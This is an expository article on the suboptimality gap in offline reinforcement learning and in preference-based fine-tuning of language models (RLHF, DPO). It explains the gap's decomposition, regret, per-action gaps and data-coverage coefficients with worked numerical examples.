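# The suboptimality gap in offline reinforcement learning and in learning from fixed preference or demonstration data

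## Learning a policy from data that cannot be extended

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make decisions guided only by a numerical reward. The algorithm returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The suboptimality gap is how much less reward this policy earns, on average, than a better one. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to learn its policy from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot test actions itself. Since 2023, theorists have applied the same analysis to language models, which developers fine-tune on fixed collections of human judgements and human-written answers.

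### States, actions and rewards

The simplest version of the problem, called a contextual bandit, has one step. The learner observes a state (or context) s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a), and the episode ends. For example, a clinic might give each patient one of two drugs and record whether the patient recovers. The patient's situation is the state, the drug is the action, and the reward might be 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise.

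A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It may put all of its probability on one action, but it need not. Its expected reward J(π) is the average true reward it collects when states arrive with their usual frequencies:

J(π) = E[r(s, a)], with s drawn from the distribution of states and a drawn from π(·|s).

Suppose all patients are alike, drug A cures all of them, and drug B cures none. A clinic that chooses each patient's drug by tossing a coin then has J = 0.5, and one that gives drug A to 80% of patients has J = 0.8.

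Most treatments take more than one decision, and each decision changes what the doctor faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which adds transition probabilities and a horizon to the bandit. The transition probability P(s′|s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the horizon H is the number of steps before the process stops. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters about the past. A run of the process, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, is called a trajectory, and J(π) becomes the expected sum of the rewards along it. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, J(π) lies between 0 and H. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this finite-horizon form and note that setting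 H = 1 gives back the contextual bandit.

Other authors let the process run forever and multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then replaces the horizon, and Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call it the effective horizon in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The occupancy d^π(s, a) is how often π visits state s and takes action a there. Occupancy has no interesting counterpart in the bandit, where the learner's actions don't affect which states arrive. Over several steps, a policy also affects which states it visits, so two policies that differ in their first action may visit quite different states afterwards.

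### A language model as a policy

A language model is a policy in this sense because, given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The terms above apply to it in two ways.

One way to model language generation as a reinforcement learning problem is to treat a whole response as a single action. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the reward is a score for the complete response, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way. Their "bandit environment" presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

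The other approach is to treat each token as an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set this out in full in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The process stops at an end-of-text token. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) defines the horizon as the maximum number of tokens.

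Both descriptions fit the same model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The two views differ in the number of steps and actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the token-level process has 100 steps with 50,000 actions at each, while the bandit has one step with about 10⁴⁷⁰ actions. A guarantee that worsens with the number of actions or with the horizon will look very different in the two views.

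Papers also differ in where they place the reward. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for giving every token its own reward. In the classical training pipeline, the reward arrives only with the last token. Rafailov and colleagues point to an awkward mixture in this pipeline, where developers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise the model token by token. The bandit view also depends on the conversation being a single exchange, and *CPGD* (2025) drops the state transitions on that condition. Once a user replies between two responses, the next state depends on the user as well as the model, so the transitions are no longer trivial.

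### Online and offline learning

An online learner collects data with its current policy, uses the observed rewards to improve that policy, and repeats. If it wrongly rates drug B above drug A, it will prescribe drug B, see the patients fail to recover and correct itself. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem as one in which the learner receives a static dataset and has no contact with the environment until training is complete. They distinguish this from "off-policy" learning, a broader term that also covers algorithms that reuse data from older policies but continue to collect more.

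People learn policies from fixed data mostly for practical reasons. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give the examples of clinical trials, recommendation systems and online teaching, where patients, users and students are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and an online learner makes its worst decisions early, when it knows least. But hospitals already have records of the treatments physicians chose.

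The policy that produced such records is called the behaviour policy or logging policy, among other names. Here we call it the reference policy, π_ref. To outperform π_ref, an offline learner must evaluate courses of action that π_ref seldom or never took, and it cannot collect new data to correct its errors about them.

The line between online and offline is blurrier for language models, because a model can generate new responses at will but cannot produce new human judgements of them. A developer who fits a reward function to a fixed set of comparisons, then uses it to score fresh responses from the model, is working online with respect to the estimated reward and offline with respect to the true one. The offline setting is the relevant one for the suboptimality gap, since J is an average of true reward. Offline theory assumes one fixed dataset, but real pipelines can repeat this process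 with new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models trained on demonstrations, but some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is not restricted to a fixed dataset. The model attempts tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems, so it gets a reward for whatever it tries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this method as the newest part of the process that turns a raw language model into a product.

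### Three kinds of fixed data

What a learner can extract from a fixed dataset depends on what the people who made it wrote down.

**Actions with observed rewards.** Each record is a triple (s, a, r), as in the clinic. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form, in which r is the true reward of the action plus random noise. The learner sees numerical rewards, but only for the actions taken, which may have been poor.

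**Comparisons.** Each record (x, y_w, y_l) contains a prompt x and two responses, the winner y_w, which a person preferred, and the loser y_l. The records don't include how good either response is or how much better the winner is.

In demonstration data, each record is a pair (x, y) of a prompt and a response that a person wrote for it, or in robotics, a state and the action that an expert took. The records contain no reward, so learning from them rests on the assumption that the demonstrator knew what to do.

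InstructGPT was trained on both human demonstrations and human preference rankings. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. For each ranking, a contractor ordered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

### From comparisons to a reward

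To get from comparisons to J(π), one needs an assumption about how preferences arise from rewards. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of preference.

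So even two judges who both follow the model will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²) when the difference between the responses is 1. The contractors in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. That rate would correspond to a difference of about 1.6 if the difference were the same for every pair, which it surely was not.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any preference. The absolute level of the reward therefore can't be learned from comparisons. This doesn't matter when choosing among responses to the same prompt, because the added number cancels there too.

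The usual way to estimate the hidden reward is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the observed preferences are most probable. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. For a whole dataset, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the procedure as minimising the average of

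−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

where r_φ is a neural network with adjustable parameters φ. Small samples can produce wild estimates. If three people compare two responses and all three prefer the first, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, and the estimate runs off to infinity. The analysis of Zhu and colleagues excludes this by confining the parameters to a bounded set.

### Staying close to the reference policy

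Developers rarely let a language model maximise an estimated reward without restraint. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π gives a response that π_ref never gives. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the new policy's responses. Dropping a response that π_ref gave therefore adds relatively little to the divergence. At the token level, the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty one token at a time.

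The regularised objective is then

J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of a unit of divergence. (Many theoretical papers, Ji and colleagues among them, write η for 1/β, so that a large η means a weak penalty.) In training, the estimated reward r_φ stands in for the true reward inside J. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form: it takes the probabilities of π_ref, multiplies each by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales them to sum to 1.

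In the clinic example, let π_ref be the coin toss and let β = 1. The coin toss scores 0.5. Giving drug A to everyone gets a reward of 1 but has a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, so it scores 0.31. The optimal policy gives drug A to 73% of patients and scores 0.62. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives drug A to almost everyone. A policy can therefore be optimal for the regularised objective and still cure fewer patients than another policy would.

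In this objective, π_ref is the policy that the learned policy should stay close to, while in the offline problem it is the policy that generated the data. Ji and colleagues assume for simplicity that these are the same policy. This is often roughly true in language-model training, but it can be false, for instance when a developer uses comparisons of another model's responses.

### Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

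Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are human-written responses. It uses maximum likelihood to make each token of a response more probable given the tokens before it. In robotics, the same procedure is called behavioural cloning. The training data contain no rewards and no examples of what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect comparisons between its responses and fit a reward model to these comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the regularised objective, using the estimated reward in place of the true one. The training signal applies to whole responses and, as Lambert stresses, includes negative examples.

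Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons but trains no separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best regularised policy. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore substitutes this scaled log-ratio for r_φ in the maximum-likelihood loss and trains the language model directly. It draws no new responses during training and works from comparisons between responses that π_ref generated. When the model that produced a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute π_ref on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between π_ref and the policy that generated the data.

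## The suboptimality gap and the quantities it is confused with

The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ is

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂),

where π* is the comparator, the policy against which we measure π̂. In the clinic example, the policy that gives drug A to 80% of patients has a gap of 0.2 against the best policy. Both terms are true expected rewards, which an offline learner cannot observe. Theorists therefore prove upper bounds on the gap from assumptions about the data.

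### Reading a bound on the gap

The comparator is usually a policy with the highest possible expected reward, in which case the gap cannot be negative. But other comparators are possible, and Jiang and Xie state their guarantees for any policy in the class that the algorithm searches. If the comparator is a coin toss, which has J = 0.5, the 80% policy has a gap of −0.3. A small gap against a weak comparator therefore does not show that a policy is nearly optimal.

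Weak comparators are useful anyway, because the data may contain much more information about them. Suppose a theorem bounds the gap by 0.6 against the optimum, with J = 1, and by 0.1 against another policy, with J = 0.8. The bound against the optimum guarantees an expected reward of 0.4, and the bound against the weaker policy guarantees 0.7. (Some variants have names of their own. The imitation gap takes the demonstrator as comparator, the regularised gap subtracts a KL penalty from both rewards, and the duality gap serves when no single reward explains the preferences.)

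A bound also depends on where episodes start. Zhu and colleagues average the gap over prompts. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines it separately for each starting state x, as V^π*(x) − V^π̂(x), where V^π(x) is the expected total reward of π from x. A model that answers 99% of prompts optimally and earns 1 less than the optimal reward on the other 1% has an average gap of 0.01. If users start sending those prompts 20% of the time, the average gap rises to 0.2. A bound that holds at every starting state still applies after such a change.

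Finally, π̂ depends on a random dataset, so the gap is random too. A high-probability bound says that the gap is at most ε for all but a fraction δ of the datasets that could have arisen. A bound in expectation averages over those datasets, separately from the average over states and actions inside J. If the gap never exceeds 1, a high-probability bound implies an expected gap of at most ε + δ. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, apply this conversion to the bound of Zhu and colleagues, which shrinks like √(log(1/δ)/n) with n comparisons. Choosing the best δ gives an expected gap of order √(log n / n). The opposite conversion is weaker. By Markov's inequality, an expected gap of 0.01 still allows up to a 10% chance of a gap of 0.1 or more. The inequality also requires that the gap is never negative, so it applies only if π̂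 cannot beat the comparator.

### Where the loss comes from

Let Ĵ(π) be the learner's estimate of J(π). Adding and subtracting the estimates for both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the learner underestimates the comparator's value. The second is the difference in estimated value between the comparator and the learned policy, which is at most zero if π̂ maximises the estimate over a set of policies that includes π*. The third is how much the learner overestimates the value of its own policy.

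Take three actions with true rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and suppose that the learner estimates them at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. It picks the third action and loses 0.8 against the first. The decomposition splits this loss as follows:

0.8 = (0.9 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.7.

Most of the loss comes from overestimating a bad action. When every estimate is within ε of the true value, the gap is at most 2ε. The largest error here is 0.7, so this bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 1.4. The gap also depends on the signs of the errors. If the learner had overestimated the first action by 0.2 instead of underestimating it, it would have chosen that action and lost nothing.

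Adding the same constant to every estimate changes the two outer brackets by opposite amounts and does not change the gap. This is convenient for comparison data, which cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses this property. Its reward-error term is the error on the competitor's trajectories minus the error on those of the policy that generated the data, so a constant error cancels.

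Jin and colleagues call underestimation of the comparator "intrinsic uncertainty", the middle bracket "optimization error" and overestimation of the learned policy "spurious correlation". The correlation arises because the learner picks π̂ for its high estimated value, which favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. The comparator is fixed before anyone sees the data, so an unbiased estimate of its value has an average error of zero.

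Suppose that ten actions all have a true reward of 0, and that the data contain one observation of each, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. This overestimate causes no suboptimality when all the actions are equally good, because the middle bracket cancels it. But if there is also an eleventh action with a true reward of 1, and its estimate is almost exact, then in about 82% of datasets at least one of the other ten has an estimate above 1, and the greedy learner chooses an action with a reward of 0 instead of 1.

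### The performance difference lemma

For problems with several steps, the standard tool is the performance difference lemma, which Jiang and Xie credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. With H steps, it reads

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E_π*[Qₕ^π̂(sₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ^π̂(sₕ)].

Here Qₕ and Vₕ include only the rewards from step h onwards. Each term is the average gain from taking the comparator's action at step h and then following π̂, instead of following π̂ from step h, over the states that the comparator reaches at that step. To prove the lemma, let the comparator choose the first h actions and π̂ the rest. Raising h from 0 to H turns π̂ into π* one action at a time, and each change alters the expected reward by one term of the sum.

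For example, suppose a doctor can order a test on the first visit, for a reward of 0, or prescribe a mild drug at once, for a reward of 0.3. On the second visit, the reward for a tested patient is 1 if the doctor picks the matching drug and 0 otherwise. The reward for an untested patient is 0.2 whatever the doctor does. The best policy tests and then matches the drug, so J(π*) = 1. The learned policy prescribes the mild drug at once, and it would pick the wrong drug for a tested patient if one appeared. Its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

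In the lemma, the first visit contributes −0.5, because testing a patient and then following π̂ would earn 0 instead of 0.5. The second visit contributes +1. Under the lemma, the gap therefore comes from a mistake in a state that π̂ never visits.

Exchanging the two policies gives another account of the same gap:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E_π̂[Vₕ*(sₕ) − Qₕ*(sₕ, aₕ)],

where V* and Q* are the values under optimal play. Now the average runs over the learned policy's own states. The first visit contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, since no action could help an untested patient by then.

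Both versions use exact Q-functions, and a learner has only an estimate f. Jiang and Xie give a generalised lemma that holds for any function f, here in its discounted form:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = 1/(1 − γ) × { E_π*[f(s, π*) − f(s, π̂)] + E_π*[Tf − f] + E_π̂[f − Tf] }.

In this formula, f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions of π in state s, and each expectation is over the discounted occupancy of the indicated policy. Tf is a one-step lookahead, equal to the true reward plus γ times the average of f at the next state, where π̂ chooses the next action. The difference f − Tf is called the Bellman error.

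The first term is the estimated advantage of the comparator's actions, and it is at most zero if π̂ always takes the action with the highest f. The second measures how far f falls below its lookahead along the comparator's path, and the third measures how far f exceeds its lookahead along the learned policy's path. With a single step, Tf is the true reward, and the expression reduces to the three-part decomposition. If f is the exact Q-function of π̂, the Bellman errors vanish and the expression becomes the performance difference lemma.

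The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies small errors. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 0.01 along the learned policy's path can contribute 1 to the gap. For methods that estimate the transition probabilities and plan in the estimated process, the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* include a version of the lemma that compares one policy in two Markov decision processes. The overestimate of π̂ is then its value in the estimated process minus its value in the real one.

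### Regret

Cumulative regret is the total reward that an online learner loses while it learns, Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], where πₜ is its policy in round t. It can be large even when the final policy has no suboptimality gap. Suppose the clinic runs a trial on 1,000 patients and tosses a coin for each. It forgoes 500 cures on average, so its regret is 500. If it then gives drug A to everyone, that policy has a gap of zero.

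Low regret implies a small gap on average. If an algorithm has a regret of 50 over 1,000 rounds, a policy drawn at random from the 1,000 it used has an expected gap of 0.05. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses this standard conversion to bound the expected suboptimality of a preference-based algorithm's average policy. A small final gap does not imply low regret, as the clinic example shows, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses its algorithm's regret and its output policy's suboptimality separately.

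Papers use different names for the suboptimality gap. Chen and Tan minimise "simple regret", which is the suboptimality gap of a bandit policy against the optimum, and they note that Zhu and colleagues call it the "performance gap". The 2026 analysis of trajectory-level supervision uses "regret" for the gap against a fixed competitor, although the data are offline. The quickest way to tell the gap from cumulative regret is usually to check whether the definition sums over rounds of learning.

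### The gap of a single action

Many papers use "suboptimality gap" for a different quantity, the per-action gap

Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

The per-action gap is the value lost by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It depends only on the decision problem, so more data doesn't change it, whereas the gap of a learned policy should shrink as the dataset grows. The two are related, since the second account of the doctor's loss above was a sum of per-action gaps along the learned policy's path.

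When per-action gaps are large, mistakes lose more value but are easier to avoid. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of the truth, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other, the greedy choice is correct. Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023) use the smallest positive per-action gap, Δ_min, in this way in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. If the data cover an optimal policy, their bound on the learned policy's suboptimality shrinks as 1/K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories, compared with 1/√K without the per-action gap. Under further conditions, the suboptimality is exactly zero beyond some finite K.

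The 1/K bound shrinks faster as the number of trajectories grows, but it scales with the fifth power of the horizon and the third power of the feature dimension, compared with powers of 2 and 1.5 for the 1/√K bound. With a horizon of 10, 10 features, Δ_min = 0.1 and the best possible coverage, the 1/K bound becomes smaller only at around 10¹¹ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are upper bounds and may be loose, so the true suboptimality may improve much sooner.

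Chen and Tan's result for comparison data shows most clearly how the per-action gap enters a bound on the policy's gap. They start with one prompt and two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, and the learner picks the response that wins more comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model with Δ = 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it fails to win a majority of 100 comparisons is below 0.003%. With Δ = 0.1, it wins only 52.5% of the time, and the bound on the chance of failure rises to 88%. When the difference is ten times smaller, a similar guarantee therefore takes about 10,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many.

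The expected loss in this example is at most Δ·exp(−cnΔ²) for some constant c. For a fixed Δ, this bound falls exponentially with n. If Δ can vary with n, the bound is largest at Δ = 1/√(2cn), where it is about 0.6/√(2cn). A problem with exponential convergence for each fixed Δ can therefore have a worst-case bound of order 1/√n.

For many prompts and responses, Chen and Tan assume that the reward is linear in known features. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, turns the observed win rates into estimates of reward differences. For each pair of responses, it combines these estimates with weights that minimise a proxy for the variance, and it then returns the response with the highest estimated reward. The expected simple regret satisfies

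E[Rₙ] ≤ exp(−n/(C·H)), with H = max γ(s, a)/Δ(s, a)².

Here H is a hardness parameter, not the horizon, and the maximum runs over all prompts and all responses other than the best. γ(s, a) is large when the data provide little information about the difference between response a and the best one. C depends only on the known bound on reward size.

The bound holds for sufficiently large n, provided that the comparisons determine every reward difference through the features. Chen and Tan prove that without this second condition, no algorithm can drive the regret to zero on all problems. They also prove a matching lower bound. For a broad set of problems, they construct a second problem of similar hardness with a different best response, and show that any algorithm must incur regret of at least exp(−n/(C′·H)) across the two. So no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H for all problems.

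It is less clear how much the exponential rate helps in practice. The hardest pair determines H, so a single prompt with two responses whose rewards differ by 0.001 multiplies γ by a million, even though choosing the worse response loses almost no reward. The theorem does not apply if the best response is not unique. Chen and Tan also give a worst-case bound for RL-LOW, of order 1/√n, that holds for every n and may be more informative when there are near-ties. In their simulation, with two states, ten actions and rewards spaced 0.05 apart, RL-LOW did worse than the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues on small datasets and better beyond about 150 comparisons.

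### Training loss, win rate and reward error

Developers can't observe the gap, so during training they watch other numbers, such as the reward model's maximum-likelihood loss on the comparisons. The lowest achievable loss depends on how noisy the judgements are. If the two responses always differ by a reward of 1, even the true reward function has an expected loss of 0.58. A model with a lower loss on its training data has started to fit the noise. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* bounds the gap using the model's expected loss minus that of the true reward, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover the competitor.

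The win rate is the share of prompts on which judges prefer the new model's response to a baseline's. It measures how often the new model is better, but depends only weakly on how much better or worse it is. Suppose a new model gains 0.5 in reward on 90% of prompts and loses 6 on the other 10%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 56% of comparisons. But its average reward is 0.15 lower than the baseline's, so its suboptimality gap relative to the baseline is 0.15.

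Reward-model error can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, the three actions have true rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the third action makes up 1% of the data and the other two share the rest equally, the estimates 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 have a root-mean-square error of about 0.16, but the greedy policy chooses the third action and loses 0.8. A reward model that doubles every true reward has an error of about 0.76, and its greedy policy loses nothing.

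More data does not always remove the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood reward estimate converges to the true reward when its error is weighted by the comparisons in the dataset. They also construct problems in which the greedy policy for that estimate has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has. The weighted error gives little weight to actions that rarely appear in the data, and the greedy policy may choose those actions.

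## Coverage: how the data limit what can be learned

An offline learner can check its estimates only against its data, but the suboptimality gap depends on the errors in those estimates under the comparator policy and the learned policy. Coverage coefficients relate the errors on the data to the errors under these policies by measuring how much more often a policy takes certain actions than they appear in the data. Nearly every upper bound on the gap includes such a coefficient.

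### From error on the data to error under another policy

In the bandit case, let e(x, y) be the estimated reward of a response minus its true reward. Suppose that the root-mean-square error on the data, √E_ref[e²], is ε, where E_ref is an average over responses from π_ref. To get the average error under another policy π, weight each response by how much more often π gives it:

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|].

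By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Hence

E_π[|e|] ≤ √C^π · ε, with C^π = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] = E_π[π/π_ref].

C^π is a coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when π = π_ref and is larger for every other policy.

For example, suppose π gives each of two responses with probability 0.5, and π_ref gives them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5. The ratios are 50 and 1, so C^π = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1 = 25.5. Its square root is about 5, so a reward error of 0.01 on the data can become about 0.05 under π. This happens if the whole error is on the rare response. The reward estimate for that response is then off by 0.1, since 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.01. Because π gives that response half the time, the error under π is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

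If π̂ maximises the estimated reward over a set that includes π*, the three-part decomposition of the gap gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C^π* + √C^π̂) · ε.

With ε = 0.01, C^π* = 4 and C^π̂ = 10,000, the bound is 1.02, of which the learned policy contributes 1. A developer may have good reason to think that the data cover π*, but the learner picks π̂ after seeing the data and may pick a policy that the data hardly cover. In the earlier example with three actions, the greedy policy chose an action that made up 1% of the data. Its coefficient is 100, so the error of 0.16 on the data could have become 1.6 under that policy, though the actual error was 0.7.

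### When the data leave out the best action

If π gives a response that π_ref never gives, C^π is infinite and the inequality is useless. A better algorithm can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and π_ref always gives B. The reward of B is 0.5, and the reward of A is either 1 or 0. The data look the same in both cases, so any algorithm gives A with the same probability p in both. Its expected gap is 0.5(1 − p) if A's reward is 1 and 0.5p if A's reward is 0. These add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however large the dataset.

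The argument also applies to rare responses. If π_ref gives A with probability 0.01, about 37% of datasets with 100 records contain no A, and those datasets give the learner no information about A. Its expected gap is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.37, or about 0.09, in one of the two cases. A dataset needs on the order of 100 records to include A at all, and 100 is also the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives A.

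Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove that coverage of an optimal policy is necessary for learning one in their linear setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with a similar result: without such coverage, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap than that of π_ref, the policy that collected the data. This limit is for the worst case. If a large dataset contains two actions in equal numbers, with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the learner can pick the better one and outperform π_ref, even if a third action, absent from the data, would have been better.

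The argument also assumes that the reward of A could be anything. If the reward of A has a known relation to the rewards of other responses, the data may not need to include A.

### Comparing the coefficients

The worst-case ratio is the largest value of π/π_ref, which is 50 in the example with two responses. It is never smaller than the average ratio C^π and can be much larger. If π gives some response 0.1% of the time and π_ref gives it with probability 10⁻⁶, the worst-case ratio is at least 1,000, but that response adds only 1 to C^π. However, Jiang and Xie use the worst-case ratio to bound the mean squared error under π, which is a stronger result than the bound on mean absolute error that C^π gives.

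The average ratio also measures how far π is from π_ref. The χ²-divergence is E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²], and expanding the square gives C^π = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref). The KL divergence is much less sensitive to large ratios because it averages their logarithms. If π moves 1% of its probability to a response that π_ref gives with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the KL divergence is about 0.17, but C^π is about a million.

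For problems with several steps, the ratio compares how often a policy and the data visit each state-action pair. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of state s and action a in the data. The discounted occupancy d^π(s, a) measures how often policy π visits the same pair, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ and the total rescaled to 1. The occupancy ratio is d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a). Chi and colleagues use its largest value for the optimal policy, C*, as their main measure of data quality. When C* is close to 1, the data resemble optimal behaviour, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imitating them may be enough.

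C* is a single-policy coefficient. Older analyses used an all-policy coefficient, the largest occupancy ratio over all policies. This is small only if the data contain a good share of everything any policy could do.

These ratios treat actions as unrelated. Linear models allow weaker coverage conditions. Suppose that a response has two features, accuracy and clarity, and that its reward is a weighted sum of the two with unknown weights. Half of the responses in the data have features (1, 0), and half have features (0, 1). A policy that always gives a third response, with features (0.5, 0.5), has an infinite density ratio because that response never appears in the data. But the error in its estimated reward is the average of the errors for the other two, so it cannot exceed the root-mean-square error on the data. The coverage coefficient computed from the features is 1.

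Two common measures of feature coverage are the relative condition number and mean-feature coverage. Let φ be the feature vector, and let Σ_π and Σ_μ be the averages of φφᵀ under π and in the data. The relative condition number is the largest ratio of uᵀΣ_πu to uᵀΣ_μu over all directions u. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) describes bounding this number as a much weaker requirement than bounding the density ratio, which can quickly become extremely large in big state spaces. Mean-feature coverage requires still less, since it involves only the average feature vector under π. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tightest known coefficient for estimating J(π) under the usual assumptions.

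For example, suppose that π chooses with equal probability between responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that the data contain only responses with features (1, 0). The data give no information about the weight of the second feature, so the relative condition number is infinite. The learner can still estimate J(π), because the errors in its reward estimates for the two responses cancel. But it cannot determine which of the two responses is better, which it must do to improve on π.

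| Coefficient | Definition | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | largest value of π/π_ref (or of d^π/μ) | a comparable share of everything π does |
| Average ratio, C^π | average of the same ratio under π | the same, except that π's rarest actions matter less |
| Relative condition number | largest ratio of uᵀΣ_πu to uᵀΣ_μu | every feature direction that π uses |
| Mean-feature coverage | φ̄ᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ̄, where φ̄ is the average of φ under π | the direction of the average feature vector |

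The worst-case ratio is always the largest of the four coefficients and mean-feature coverage the smallest, with ties possible. The average ratio and the relative condition number fall between them, and either can be the larger. The two feature coefficients are informative only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If accuracy is worthless without clarity, the reward in the example is not such a sum, and even a coefficient of 1 guarantees nothing about the third response.

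When the comparator is an unknown optimal policy, nobody can calculate its coefficient exactly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and lists approximate diagnostics, such as the effective sample size. For a known policy in a bandit, the effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by C^π. If C^π = 25.5, 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 39.

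### Importance sampling and the horizon

The weighting in the first formula also gives a way to estimate J(π) without any model of the rewards. Importance sampling takes the total reward of each recorded trajectory, multiplies it by

π(a₁|s₁)/π_ref(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_ref(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/π_ref(a_H|s_H),

and averages over the dataset. The estimate is unbiased as long as π_ref sometimes takes every action that π takes. Jiang and Xie note that companies use the method for contextual bandits, where H = 1.

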